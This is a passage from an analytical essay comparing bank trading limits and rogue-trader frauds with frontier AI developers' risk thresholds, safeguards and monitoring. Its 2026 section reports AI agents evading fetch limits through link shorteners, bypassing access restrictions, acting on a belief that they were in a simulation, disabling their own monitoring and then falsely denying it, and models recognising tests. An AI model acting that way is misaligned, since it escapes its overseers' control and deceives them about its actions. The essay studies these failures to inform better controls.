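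Whether an alarming estimate turns out to be accurate is a poor guide to whether people should have believed it. JPMorgan's capital model estimated a possible $6.3 billion loss, and the bank lost $6.2 billion. The close match was partly luck, because the model estimated an extreme loss over a year, not the most likely one. Even if staff had sound technical objections to the estimate, they would have been wrong to dismiss it without a thorough check, because it was so much larger than earlier ones.

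### The breaches nobody investigated

Investigators study breaches that came before large losses. Suppose banks tolerate 1,000 serious breaches and ten lead to disasters. An investigator who examines only those ten will find ignored warnings every time, even though the other 990 did no comparable harm. Now suppose banks promptly cut the risk after another 1,000 similar breaches. If two of those led to disasters, tolerating a breach would be five times as dangerous as cutting the risk. If ten did, the two responses would be equally dangerous. The four cases cannot show which is closer to the truth.

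Some of the Archegos breaches that Credit Suisse tolerated ended well. From 2017 the bank required that no more than 75% of Archegos's combined portfolio be a bet in one direction. Archegos exceeded this threshold several times. The bank gave it up to five months to comply, and it generally did. Archegos had also never missed a margin call, which a manager mentioned in its favour at the September 2020 committee meeting. This record gave staff some reason to trust Archegos, but little evidence about whether it could pay after a much larger loss.

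Cases of successful enforcement are even harder to find. If a manager had made JPMorgan's traders cut their portfolio in January 2012, the bank might have lost $200 million, and nobody outside would have known about the larger loss it had avoided. The traders might have blamed the limit for the loss.

Large US banks must keep records of breaches and limit increases on market-making desks, and regulators could use these records to make a fairer comparison. They could match breaches of similar size, then compare later losses on desks that cut risk with those on desks that received a higher limit or more time. Managers probably force cuts when a position looks most dangerous, so even this comparison could make enforcement look less effective than it is.

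## Investigations of traders who hid positions from their limits

Internal reports at Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse showed the limit breaches, although JPMorgan's traders had misstated some prices. Traders can keep a breach out of such reports by falsifying their trading records. When VaR misses the risk of lawful trades, by contrast, the bank at least has a true list of its positions.

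### How an invented trade defeats a net limit

Suppose a desk may hold a net position (purchases minus sales) of at most $50 million in index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. Its gross position is purchases plus sales.

| What the trader does | Recorded net position | Recorded gross position | True net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $1,000m and sells $970m | $30m | $1,970m | $30m |
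| Buys $1,000m and invents a sale of $970m | $30m | $1,970m | $1,000m |
| Buys $1,000m and records only $30m of it | $30m | $30m | $1,000m |

The desk appears to use 60% of its limit in every row. VaR and stress tests don't help, because the bank calculates them from the same records. With daily volatility of 1%, the bank would calculate a 99% VaR of about $0.7 million in every row, but the true figure in the last two rows is about $23 million.

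A gross limit cannot distinguish the honest desk in the first row from the dishonest one in the second. It helps only by capping how much a trader can invent, so it works best on a desk that normally trades little. It doesn't help in the third row, because most of the purchase is missing from the bank's records. To find that trade, the bank has to compare its records with the exchange's.

Cash is harder to falsify. If the index rises by 5%, the trader in the second row gains $50 million on the real purchase and shows a loss of $48.5 million on the invented sale. The desk therefore reports a profit of $1.5 million, but the exchange pays the bank $50 million in cash.

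### Société Générale, 2005–2008

Jérôme Kerviel traded exchange-listed products at the French bank Société Générale, on a desk whose net position was limited to €125 million. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), an internal inspection report, traces his first hidden positions to 2005. By the end of June 2007 he had secretly bet €28 billion on a fall in share indices. He closed that position, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and closed that too. In January 2008 he bet on a rise instead, and by January 18 the position had reached €49 billion, or 392 times the desk's limit. A 1% fall in the indices would have cost the bank €490 million.

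The inspectors found 947 invented trades that hid these risks. Kerviel chose trades that nobody would confirm for some time, such as those with a delayed start date or with another company in the group, and cancelled them before anyone checked. His manager compared the desk's net position with its limit, and the inspectors were satisfied with how he did it, but the comparison could not reveal the fraud because the figures included the invented trades.

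Kerviel's hidden profits reached €1.5 billion by the end of 2007. He lowered his reported profit by entering pairs of invented trades. In one pair, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, which showed a loss of €22.7 million without changing his position. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it sold his January position over three days, and the 2007 profits reduced its overall loss to €4.9 billion.

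Many people saw signs of this activity:

- The desk had no direct manager from mid-January to April 2007, when the large positions began. Kerviel approved the March earnings of his own main account.
- In July 2007 a more senior manager learned that the account had borrowed €500 million on two occasions, and did not react.
- In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about Kerviel's trading. It mentioned purchases of 6,000 futures contracts in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. His manager did nothing, and compliance staff passed on Kerviel's explanation.
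- His main account had paid €6.2 million in brokers' commissions by the end of the year, equal to 28% of its earnings.

On October 24, 2007, risk staff also reported a €10 million breach of the desk's limit. They traced it to €25 million of positions in three companies' shares that Kerviel had not covered with invented trades. He answered the e-mail about the breach himself and confirmed it, and a week later his hidden position stood at €30 billion.

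The bank discovered the fraud through its capital calculations. In early January 2008 Kerviel changed the named counterparty on eight invented trades from a group company to an outside broker. On January 7 the credit risk system showed an enormous exposure to that broker, which staff took for an error. Kerviel cancelled the trades two days later, which cleared the alert, and staff closed the matter. But accountants had already received the old data for a separate calculation, and on January 15 they began asking why the capital requirement was so high. Kerviel then named a different bank as the counterparty and supplied a forged e-mail. A colleague proposed calling that bank on Saturday, January 19, and the call revealed that the trade did not exist. If someone had made such a call on January 8, the bank could have found the fraud while Kerviel was still building the position.

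Control staff seldom broke their procedures, but the inspectors found that they rarely looked further than required. The bank lacked some useful checks, such as ones on cancelled trades and on positions with a very large face value. Other checks came too late. Kerviel also used "provisions", adjustments meant to correct errors in a pricing model, which the bank checked only at the end of each month. These adjustments rarely exceeded €1 million, but his nine ranged from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion. An automatic query about every adjustment over €10 million would have caught all nine and flagged few others. A separate review by the accounting firm PwC found that control staff had not kept pace with trading, according to Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

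Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew. The inspectors concluded that they knew neither the size of his positions nor how he hid them, but the inspectors worked for the bank and could not question his former manager. The French news site Mediapart quotes a later report that doubts his direct superior was unaware, because there were so many alerts in 2007. Both accounts may be partly right. The inspectors found that managers had tolerated smaller intraday bets outside his job, so they could have known he was breaking the rules without imagining a position of €49 billion.

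### UBS, 2008–2011

UBS examined its defences in July 2008 because of the Société Générale loss. Its reviewers found that reports on cancelled and amended trades were ineffective and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a special review of the business that traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares. Five months later, Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the London ETF desk, began hiding trades.

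The FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined UBS £29.7 million. Its *Final Notice* (2012) reports that in December 2010 UBS decided it had dealt with the weaknesses, partly through a new computer system for supervisors. The bank dropped the special review because auditors had recently covered the desk. By then, Adoboli had been hiding trades for two years. In September 2011 UBS discovered losses of $2.3 billion.

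From spring 2011 the desk could hold a net position of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli disguised much larger bets on share indices with invented ETF trades and internal trades with no second party, and he recorded some real futures trades late. The Swiss regulator FINMA (2012) adds that he kept what he called an "umbrella", which he used to smooth his profits and losses.

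UBS now had reports on cancelled, amended and late trades. The desk had moved to another division in April 2011 and had a new supervisor in the United States, but the report on ETF trades still went to the old supervisor. The report on futures did not work until August 26, and then went only to the traders.

The desk also breached its limits openly four times between June 23 and July 15. After one breach, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit but reminded them that they needed permission. On another occasion, Adoboli asked for permission to exceed his limit overnight. Managers took no specific action on the other two. The FSA concluded that failing to discipline the desk left risk-taking unchecked, but it does not say whether investigating those breaches would have uncovered the hidden positions.

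The desk's profits were a clearer warning. It earned $9 million in 2010 and $52 million in the second quarter of 2011 alone, about 23 times the previous year's quarterly average. UBS had raised the desk's risk limits, but by much less. The finance staff who checked the desk's profits did not ask for a detailed explanation, and in August they accepted Adoboli's requests to set aside $1.6 billion of profits and losses as errors or timing differences. That month, a committee discussed an unexplained difference of 209 million Swiss francs in the desk's records and concluded that no money was at risk.

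The FSA based these findings on an independent investigation that it and FINMA had asked UBS to commission. UBS settled early, so it did not contest the findings at length. The FSA also had a stake in them, since it had been satisfied in 2008 with the bank's plans to fix the weaknesses. A London court convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting.

### National Australia Bank, 2001–2004

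At National Australia Bank (NAB), the currency-options desk exceeded its limits even with false trades on its books, and managers let it continue. Four traders had hidden losses since September 2001, according to the PwC investigation described in The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*. By September 2003 they were hiding A$35 million in losses, while the desk appeared to have made A$37 million that year. They then increased their bet on the US dollar, which fell. Junior staff raised the alarm, and the loss turned out to be A$360 million.

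The traders entered false trades, misreported real ones and valued their positions at wrong exchange rates. Some of the false trades were internal deals that only one side had recorded, according to Rajwade's *Internal control of derivatives* (2004). The Treasurer (2004), a magazine for corporate finance staff, reports that the traders had an hour to reverse false entries before the back office began its checks. In October 2003 the back office stopped checking internal option trades.

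After NAB upgraded its risk system that same month, the desk's VaR was consistently above its limit, but managers dismissed the figures as unreliable, according to Risk.net's *Learning lessons from NAB*. *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses* (Skeers, 2004), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, cites PwC's report for a VaR limit of A$3.25 million and about 800 limit breaches. The joint head of foreign exchange authorised each breach. Risk staff did not take the matter to the chief executive, according to Risk.net's *NAB publishes report on options losses*.

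One of the traders, David Bullen, gave a different account, telling the Australian Financial Review that risk staff had signed off the breaches every day, as Greg Ansley of the New Zealand Herald reported. Bullen denied falsifying reports and had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. Approval by the head of foreign exchange would mean that the business was excusing its own breaches, but if risk staff approved them, the independent check had failed too.

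Australia's bank regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, found that NAB had no formal policy on limit breaches and that it was unclear who could enforce the limits. It also found that the VaR figures were inaccurate, according to Risk.net's *NAB releases Apra report*. The managers were therefore right to distrust VaR, but they had no better measure to replace it. A desk that trades options without a reliable measure of risk needs smaller limits and closer attention, and it should not be allowed to exceed its limits.

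The VaR limit also covered only market risk. Thomson and Jain (2006), in *Corporate Governance Failure And Its Impact On National Australia Bank's Performance*, note that the loss counted as operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people or systems. Even if a board sets a cautious appetite for market risk, the bank can lose far more than that appetite allows if its records of positions are wrong.

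### Controls that would have caught them

| Control | Société Générale | UBS | National Australia Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross limit | Would have revealed billions of euros of invented trades | Would have revealed invented trades, but not real ones recorded late | Might have revealed false internal options |
| Confirmation by the other party | One telephone call revealed the fraud | Systems accepted internal trades without a second party | Back office stopped checking internal options |
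| Review of cancelled and amended trades | None | Reports went to the wrong people | Traders could reverse entries before checks began |
| Questions about profits | Kerviel reported €25m from a strategy that had earned about €3m | Nobody explained the jump in revenue | Bank paid the traders A$790,000 in bonuses |
| Independent staff | Kerviel's assistant entered almost 15% of the invented trades | Some control staff hoped to become traders | Head of foreign exchange authorised breaches |

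Compulsory leave would probably have worked best against Kerviel. He had to keep cancelling and replacing invented trades, and a colleague running his positions for two weeks would have received the questions about those trades. His managers raised his reluctance to take holidays four times but accepted his explanations. Leave would have been less useful at NAB, where four traders worked together and could have covered for one another.

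A limit can restrain traders only if they cannot alter the records used to check it, so comparing the desk's records with outside ones matters more than the exact size of the limit. After Société Générale discovered Kerviel's hidden positions, its inspectors compared the futures in the trading system with the records of the institution that held them and found 24 invented trades as of January 18. Nightly comparisons would have given Kerviel much less time to hide a futures position.

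More checks also produce more false alarms. Staff at UBS were so used to discrepancies on the ETF desk that they stopped investigating them, and they saw their job as helping traders clear them. Banks can start with the largest discrepancies and require someone other than the trader to explain each one. They should also keep an alert open after the trader cancels the trade that caused it, since Kerviel and Adoboli both hid discrepancies by changing the records.

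### Positions that disappear by evening

A trader can also avoid an end-of-day limit without inventing anything, by closing a position before evening. If someone buys €1 billion of index futures in the morning and the index falls by 3% before they sell in the afternoon, the bank loses €30 million.

Kerviel's managers tolerated such bets for years, and the inspectors found no formal record of a limit on them. The inspectors concluded that this tolerance helped him operate more freely. UBS did set a limit for the day, but its finance staff never analysed the size of the desk's positions during the day, even though the desk's evening positions could not explain its profits.

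Risk.net's *SG trader dismissals shine spotlight on intraday limit controls* reports that Société Générale has since found unauthorised intraday bets by a trader in delta one options. Kerviel's desk was also part of a business called Delta One. Risk experts told Risk.net that many banks rely on daily reports and cannot monitor intraday limits effectively in real time, while trading in options that expire the same day is growing.

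Recalculating the VaR of an options desk after every trade is difficult, but a bank can check the size of an order before sending it to an exchange. If Société Générale had capped Kerviel's futures position at €125 million, software could have stopped him after he bought roughly 625 of the 6,000 contracts that Eurex asked about. Orders placed through a broker would need the same check. In November 2007, Fimat, a broker that Société Générale owned, began investigating the growth in its business from Kerviel's trading. Its investigators suggested contacting the bank, but Fimat's managers thought this was premature.

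### Cases that never reach an investigator

All three frauds lasted more than two years and came to light only after the losses or invented trades became too large to ignore. Smaller frauds attract much less attention. Finance Magnates reported that a trader at the Australian bank Westpac made more than 100 fictitious entries and that the bank wrote off about A$17.6 million in its accounts to March 2011. That is about a twentieth of NAB's loss.

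Hidden bets that succeed may leave no loss to investigate. By December 31, 2007, Kerviel had closed his secret index positions with a profit of €1.5 billion. A trader who made a few million euros in the same way and then stopped could pass the gain off as ordinary earnings. Société Générale searched its other trading businesses for Kerviel's techniques and found no similar fraud, but that search could have missed a trader who used different ones.

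## What an AI developer's limits would inherit from banks

Suppose the board of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, has set the highest yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that it will accept. The company still has to turn that number into rules for the staff who train models, the products that let customers use them, and the AI agents that work on the company's own computers. A bank's limit hierarchy does the same for trading losses.

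Siméon Campos and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A developer would set a risk tolerance and translate it into measurable indicators of how dangerous a model's abilities are and how well the safeguards work. When an ability crosses its threshold, the matching safeguard has to reach a required standard. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung are more cautious in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They think a ceiling on the probability of harm is better in principle, but that estimates of that probability are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They would use the ceiling to help choose thresholds for a model's abilities, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

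### The limits developers already have

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These policies typically use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

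The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third applies to models that could plausibly commit serious sabotage because a company relies on them so heavily and gives them so much access. The fourth applies to models that can automate or greatly accelerate research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

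Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has critical capability levels and, since April 2026, tracked capability levels below them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that at a tracked level, the company must assess and reduce a risk that has become significant but is not yet critical. Banks use amber and red thresholds in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities.

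Below these thresholds are more practical limits. The table gives examples from the three companies.

| Layer | Limit | Who approves or makes exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk is acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Model | Capability thresholds | At OpenAI, company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Deployment | Filters against weapons requests; a written safety case | Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters; a governance body at Google DeepMind approves the safety case |
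| Staff | Temporary, minimal access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | More than one person, under plans Anthropic published in 2024 |
| Agents | Closed test environments, network restrictions, blocked actions | Seldom public |

The entry on Google DeepMind's safety cases comes from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The plans for access to model weights come from Anthropic (2026), which described them as non-binding.

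In bank terms, Anthropic's thresholds are now closer to soft limits than to hard ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, its commitment to delay has depended on competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. Otherwise, crossing a threshold leads to analysis, disclosure and planned safeguards, but not necessarily to a halt.

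Anthropic's rules for exceptions are looser than a bank's. The company may depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks noteworthy departures and reports them, generally in its next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The policy doesn't set an expiry date for temporary departures or limit the size of departure that a particular manager may approve. Anthropic may have stricter internal rules, but an outsider can't tell from the policy whether an exception meant to last two weeks has lasted five months.

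The three companies also do not appear to have published a total probability of catastrophe and divided it among their models or products. The closest thing to a total is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The August edition assesses eight ways a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe, then rates the overall risk in words. Anthropic raised that rating from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

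Risks rated in words are hard to add up. If "very low" meant anything from one in a million to one in 10,000 a year, eight risks with that rating could total anything from one in 125,000 to one in 1,250 a year. A board that had set a ceiling of one in 10,000 on the total could not tell whether the company was within it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with EU law, goes a little further. It asks a developer to judge whether each major risk from a model is acceptable, and whether the model's overall risk is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI says it wrote to show how its practices fit the code and California law, sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI, 2026). But the code's overall judgement covers one model at a time, so a developer with five models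 could find each acceptable without considering the five together.

### Matching the parts

| Part of a bank's system | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of account: money | Yearly probability of catastrophe | Nobody can observe it, and catastrophes differ in size |
| Sub-limits for desks | Shares of the probability for each deployment | Deployments share models and safeguards |
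| Independent measurement | Internal safety staff and outside reviewers | The developer controls what outsiders see |
| Temporary excess | Exemption for a trusted user, or a safeguard switched off for a time | Exceptions may have no expiry date |
| Netting against a hedge | Subtracting the effect of safeguards, or the risk that rivals pose anyway | Safeguards can fail together, and rivals' risk does not reduce the developer's own |
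| Backtesting | Comparing predicted with actual safeguard failures | The catastrophe itself is too rare to count |

Independent measurement has improved but remains weaker than at a bank, where risk staff can normally see every desk's positions each day. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

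Anthropic's policy now bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the reviewers. But the policy requires a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted important information from the public version.

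Another weakness is that the August report describes the company's models as of July 15. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If a trading desk's risk staff took a month to report its positions, the desk would effectively have no limit.

An AI developer can also net its risk against its competitors' by arguing that its own model adds little because they will release similar ones anyway. Suppose three developers each create a one in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and each subtracts 90% of it for this reason. Their reported risks add up to about 3 in 100,000, but the public faces about 3 in 10,000. A bank would not let a desk reduce its VaR just because traders elsewhere held the same bonds, and would worry more, since they might all sell at once.

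Anthropic considers competitors because, if a careful developer stops, the least careful ones may set the pace. That is a serious argument about whether to continue, but it does not change how much risk the developer creates. Anthropic's policy partly recognises this. The company promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. A director in either company should see the risk before and after any allowance for competitors, because senior managers at UBS saw only net positions and missed tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities.

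### Dividing one chance in 10,000

This example uses invented numbers. A developer accepts a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. It has four deployments: a public chatbot, a programming service, a version with fewer restrictions for trusted customers, and agents that do research for the developer. It divides the total equally, so each deployment has a sub-limit of one in 40,000, or 0.0025%.

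The chance that at least one deployment causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the four separate chances:

P(at least one) ≤ 4 × 0.0025% = 0.01%.

The sum is exact if no two deployments ever cause catastrophes in the same year. If they sometimes do, the sum counts those years more than once, so the true figure is lower. It is 0.0099996% if the deployments are independent and 0.0025% if all four always fail together. The company therefore stays within its total whatever the correlation. VaR doesn't give banks this guarantee, since two desks that each have a VaR of zero can have a large combined VaR.

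Correlation still affects how bad the worst year would be. If all four deployments fail together, the company causes four catastrophes instead of one. The sum also covers only what is on the list, so the company needs to reserve part of the total for any other risks it faces, such as theft of a model's weights or harm caused by a model during training.

The greater danger is inside each deployment. Suppose the chatbot has a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a monitor that alerts staff in time to stop any that get through. One capable attacker tries to misuse the chatbot each year, and a catastrophe follows only if both safeguards fail. Each fails 0.5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

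0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%,

which exactly meets the sub-limit. But if the monitor fails in 20% of the cases in which the filter does, the chance is

0.5% × 20% = 0.1%,

or one in 1,000. That is 40 times the sub-limit and ten times the limit for the whole company.

| How often the monitor fails when the filter has failed | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Multiple of the sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 1 in 40,000 | 1 |
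| 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 in 4,000 | 10 |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| 100% | 1 in 200 | 200 |

A figure of 20% would not be surprising. The developer may have trained both safeguards on the same examples, so a request in an unusual code could get past both. An attacker who has beaten the filter is also likely to be more skilled than average.

The 20% case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between the two safeguards' failures. In the bank with four desks, a correlation of 0.2 instead of zero raised the firm's VaR by about a quarter, from $79 million to $100 million. For the developer's two safeguards, the same correlation multiplies the risk by 40, because the developer is relying on two rare failures almost never happening together. UBS made a related mistake when it counted protection on a few percent of a position as a full hedge.

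A third safeguard helps less than it would if the safeguards failed independently. If it also fails in 20% of the cases that get past the other two, the risk falls to one in 5,000, which is still eight times the sub-limit. To meet the sub-limit with only two safeguards and a 20% overlap, the filter could fail at most once in 8,000 attempts.

The risk also rises with the number of attempts. If ten capable attackers try each year instead of one, the risk is about ten times the sub-limit, even when the two safeguards are independent. The chatbot could therefore breach its limit by becoming more popular, much as a trader can breach a VaR limit when markets become more volatile.

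A safeguard's overall failure rate also depends on how often it runs. If the filter fails 0.5% of the time when it is running but does not run on 2% of conversations, its overall failure rate is about 2.5%, five times the assumed figure. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors were probably less likely than the general public to seek a weapon, so the added risk may have been small. But any estimate of the company's risk that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong for those eleven months.

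### How much testing can confirm

No developer could verify the one in 10,000 figure from its own safety record. If the yearly risk were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of going *n* years without a catastrophe would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% after about 30,000 years, so a developer would need that many years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that its risk was no higher. For one deployment's sub-limit of one in 40,000, it would need about 120,000 years. A single year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence, because even a company with a 1% yearly risk would have a 99% chance of avoiding one that year.

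A bank can backtest its VaR because it expects losses to exceed a 99% estimate two or three times a year. A developer also needs something that happens often enough to test. It can test the filter alone. If the filter catches about 600 dangerous requests in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 0.5% of such requests.

That test does not measure how often the monitor fails after the filter has failed. To measure this, the developer needs requests that have already got past the filter. If the monitor catches 14 of them in a row, a 20% failure rate is unlikely. To show with similar confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5%, it would have to catch about 600 in a row. If the filter lets through one dangerous request in 200, finding those 600 by chance would take about 120,000 dangerous requests. Skilled testers can find them faster by looking for weaknesses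 in the filter, but their attacks may differ from those of a real attacker.

AI models can make the tests less reliable by behaving differently when they detect one. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Bank traders also know how the bank measures them, and the models of trader behaviour suggest that this can make a limit useless. But changes in market prices do not depend on whether a bank is running a backtest.

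### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

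The link-shortening cases resemble a familiar weakness of bank limits, which do little if a trader can take the same risk through another product. A limit on the addresses an agent may request likewise does little if another service can forward the request. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This hard limit works without an estimate of how likely a model is to misbehave, but it makes testing less realistic because evaluators cannot see what the model would do with live access.

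An earlier incident shows why such a limit should not depend on a model's judgement. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about cases the company had disclosed. In one, the model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. A network block would have stopped the package whether or not that conclusion was correct. The earliest case dated from April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so its routine monitoring had not detected the cases.

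OpenAI had problems with authority as well as access. In October it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. Banks deal with unclear permission by delegating authority in writing. An AI developer can go further and give the agent no permission to change the monitor, so it doesn't matter how the agent interprets an instruction to, say, speed up a slow system. The false denial is a reason to rely on logs that the agent can't edit, just as banks could find invented trades by comparing traders' records with outside ones.

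In August OpenAI had already tightened sandboxing (the use of closed test environments), network access and permissions after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, at the same time, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

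Lehman Brothers repeatedly raised its own limits, so it should worry us when a company rewrites a limit just as it reaches it. But OpenAI had written most of those thresholds years earlier, when nobody had a model that could reach them, and some probably did need revision. OpenAI was right to pause the largest run during the rewrite. The pause resembles a ban on new trades while a bank checks a disputed risk model, although risk can still grow through other runs.

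### A threshold of two

METR's dispute with Anthropic concerned a measurement close to a limit. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means the company makes two years of normal progress in one. If normal progress multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

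In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

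In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic might already have crossed. Both conclusions can be true, because a company can breach a warning level long before a catastrophe becomes likely.

An estimate of 1.97 is 98.5% of a limit of 2. An error of even 10% could put the true figure anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2, so how close the company was to the threshold mattered more than whether it had crossed it. A bank would report 98.5% limit use to its managers, and an amber threshold at 80% of the limit, or 1.6, would have started the discussion sooner. Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible, but it does not set one for automated research.

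METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more internal evidence. According to Brinsa, most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check how it reached them. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

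The definition had also changed twice that year. In April Anthropic clarified that "double the rate" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. On July 8, a week before the date the August report covered, it added that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and has been hard to define. That explanation is reasonable, but each change can affect whether the company is in breach. At a bank, a director would want to see limit use under the old and new definitions side by side.

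Anthropic also moved a much simpler limit, its three-month deadline for model evaluations. In 2024 it completed one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months. It argued that the extra days had produced better tests and that a short interval led to rushed ones. A temporary excess of a week or two, approved by someone outside the testing team, might have solved the same problem without changing the limit. In Anthropic's favour, it published both the delay and the change. JPMorgan's new VaR model also ended a breach, but the public learned this only after the bank's losses.

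### Why the analogy may fail

A bank can add a loss on bonds to a loss on currencies because both are measured in money. An AI developer has to compare a biological attack with sabotage of its safety research, whose effects might appear years later. It could convert everything into expected deaths, but a one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths would then count the same as 100 certain deaths. Many people would consider the first much worse, and a risk department can't determine by measurement whether they are right.

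A bank also holds capital against its losses. If a desk loses $500 million, the shareholders bear the loss, and the bank can correct the limit and continue. A developer has no comparable reserve against a pandemic, and most of the people harmed would be neither its shareholders nor its customers. Banks can harm outsiders too, as when desks near their limits bought fewer bonds in March 2020, but governments can usually replace lost money. A system of limits that improves mainly through its own failures is unsuitable for irreversible harms.

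The lack of data makes both problems worse. A manager who wants to release a model can lower a safeguard's assumed failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check the new figure against. Silicon Valley Bank ended a breach in much the same way, by assuming that its depositors would stay longer. A precise sub-limit could even make a developer less safe if people stopped asking where the probabilities came from.

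These objections count more against using a probability as an operating limit than against calculating one. By doing the calculation, the developer learns that it needs to know how often the monitor fails when the filter already has, which a rating of "low" might never have led anyone to ask. Koessler and colleagues' compromise therefore seems right for now. Developers would use probabilities to think about the total risk and set operational limits in units that staff can check.

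### Limits on access, spending and permissions

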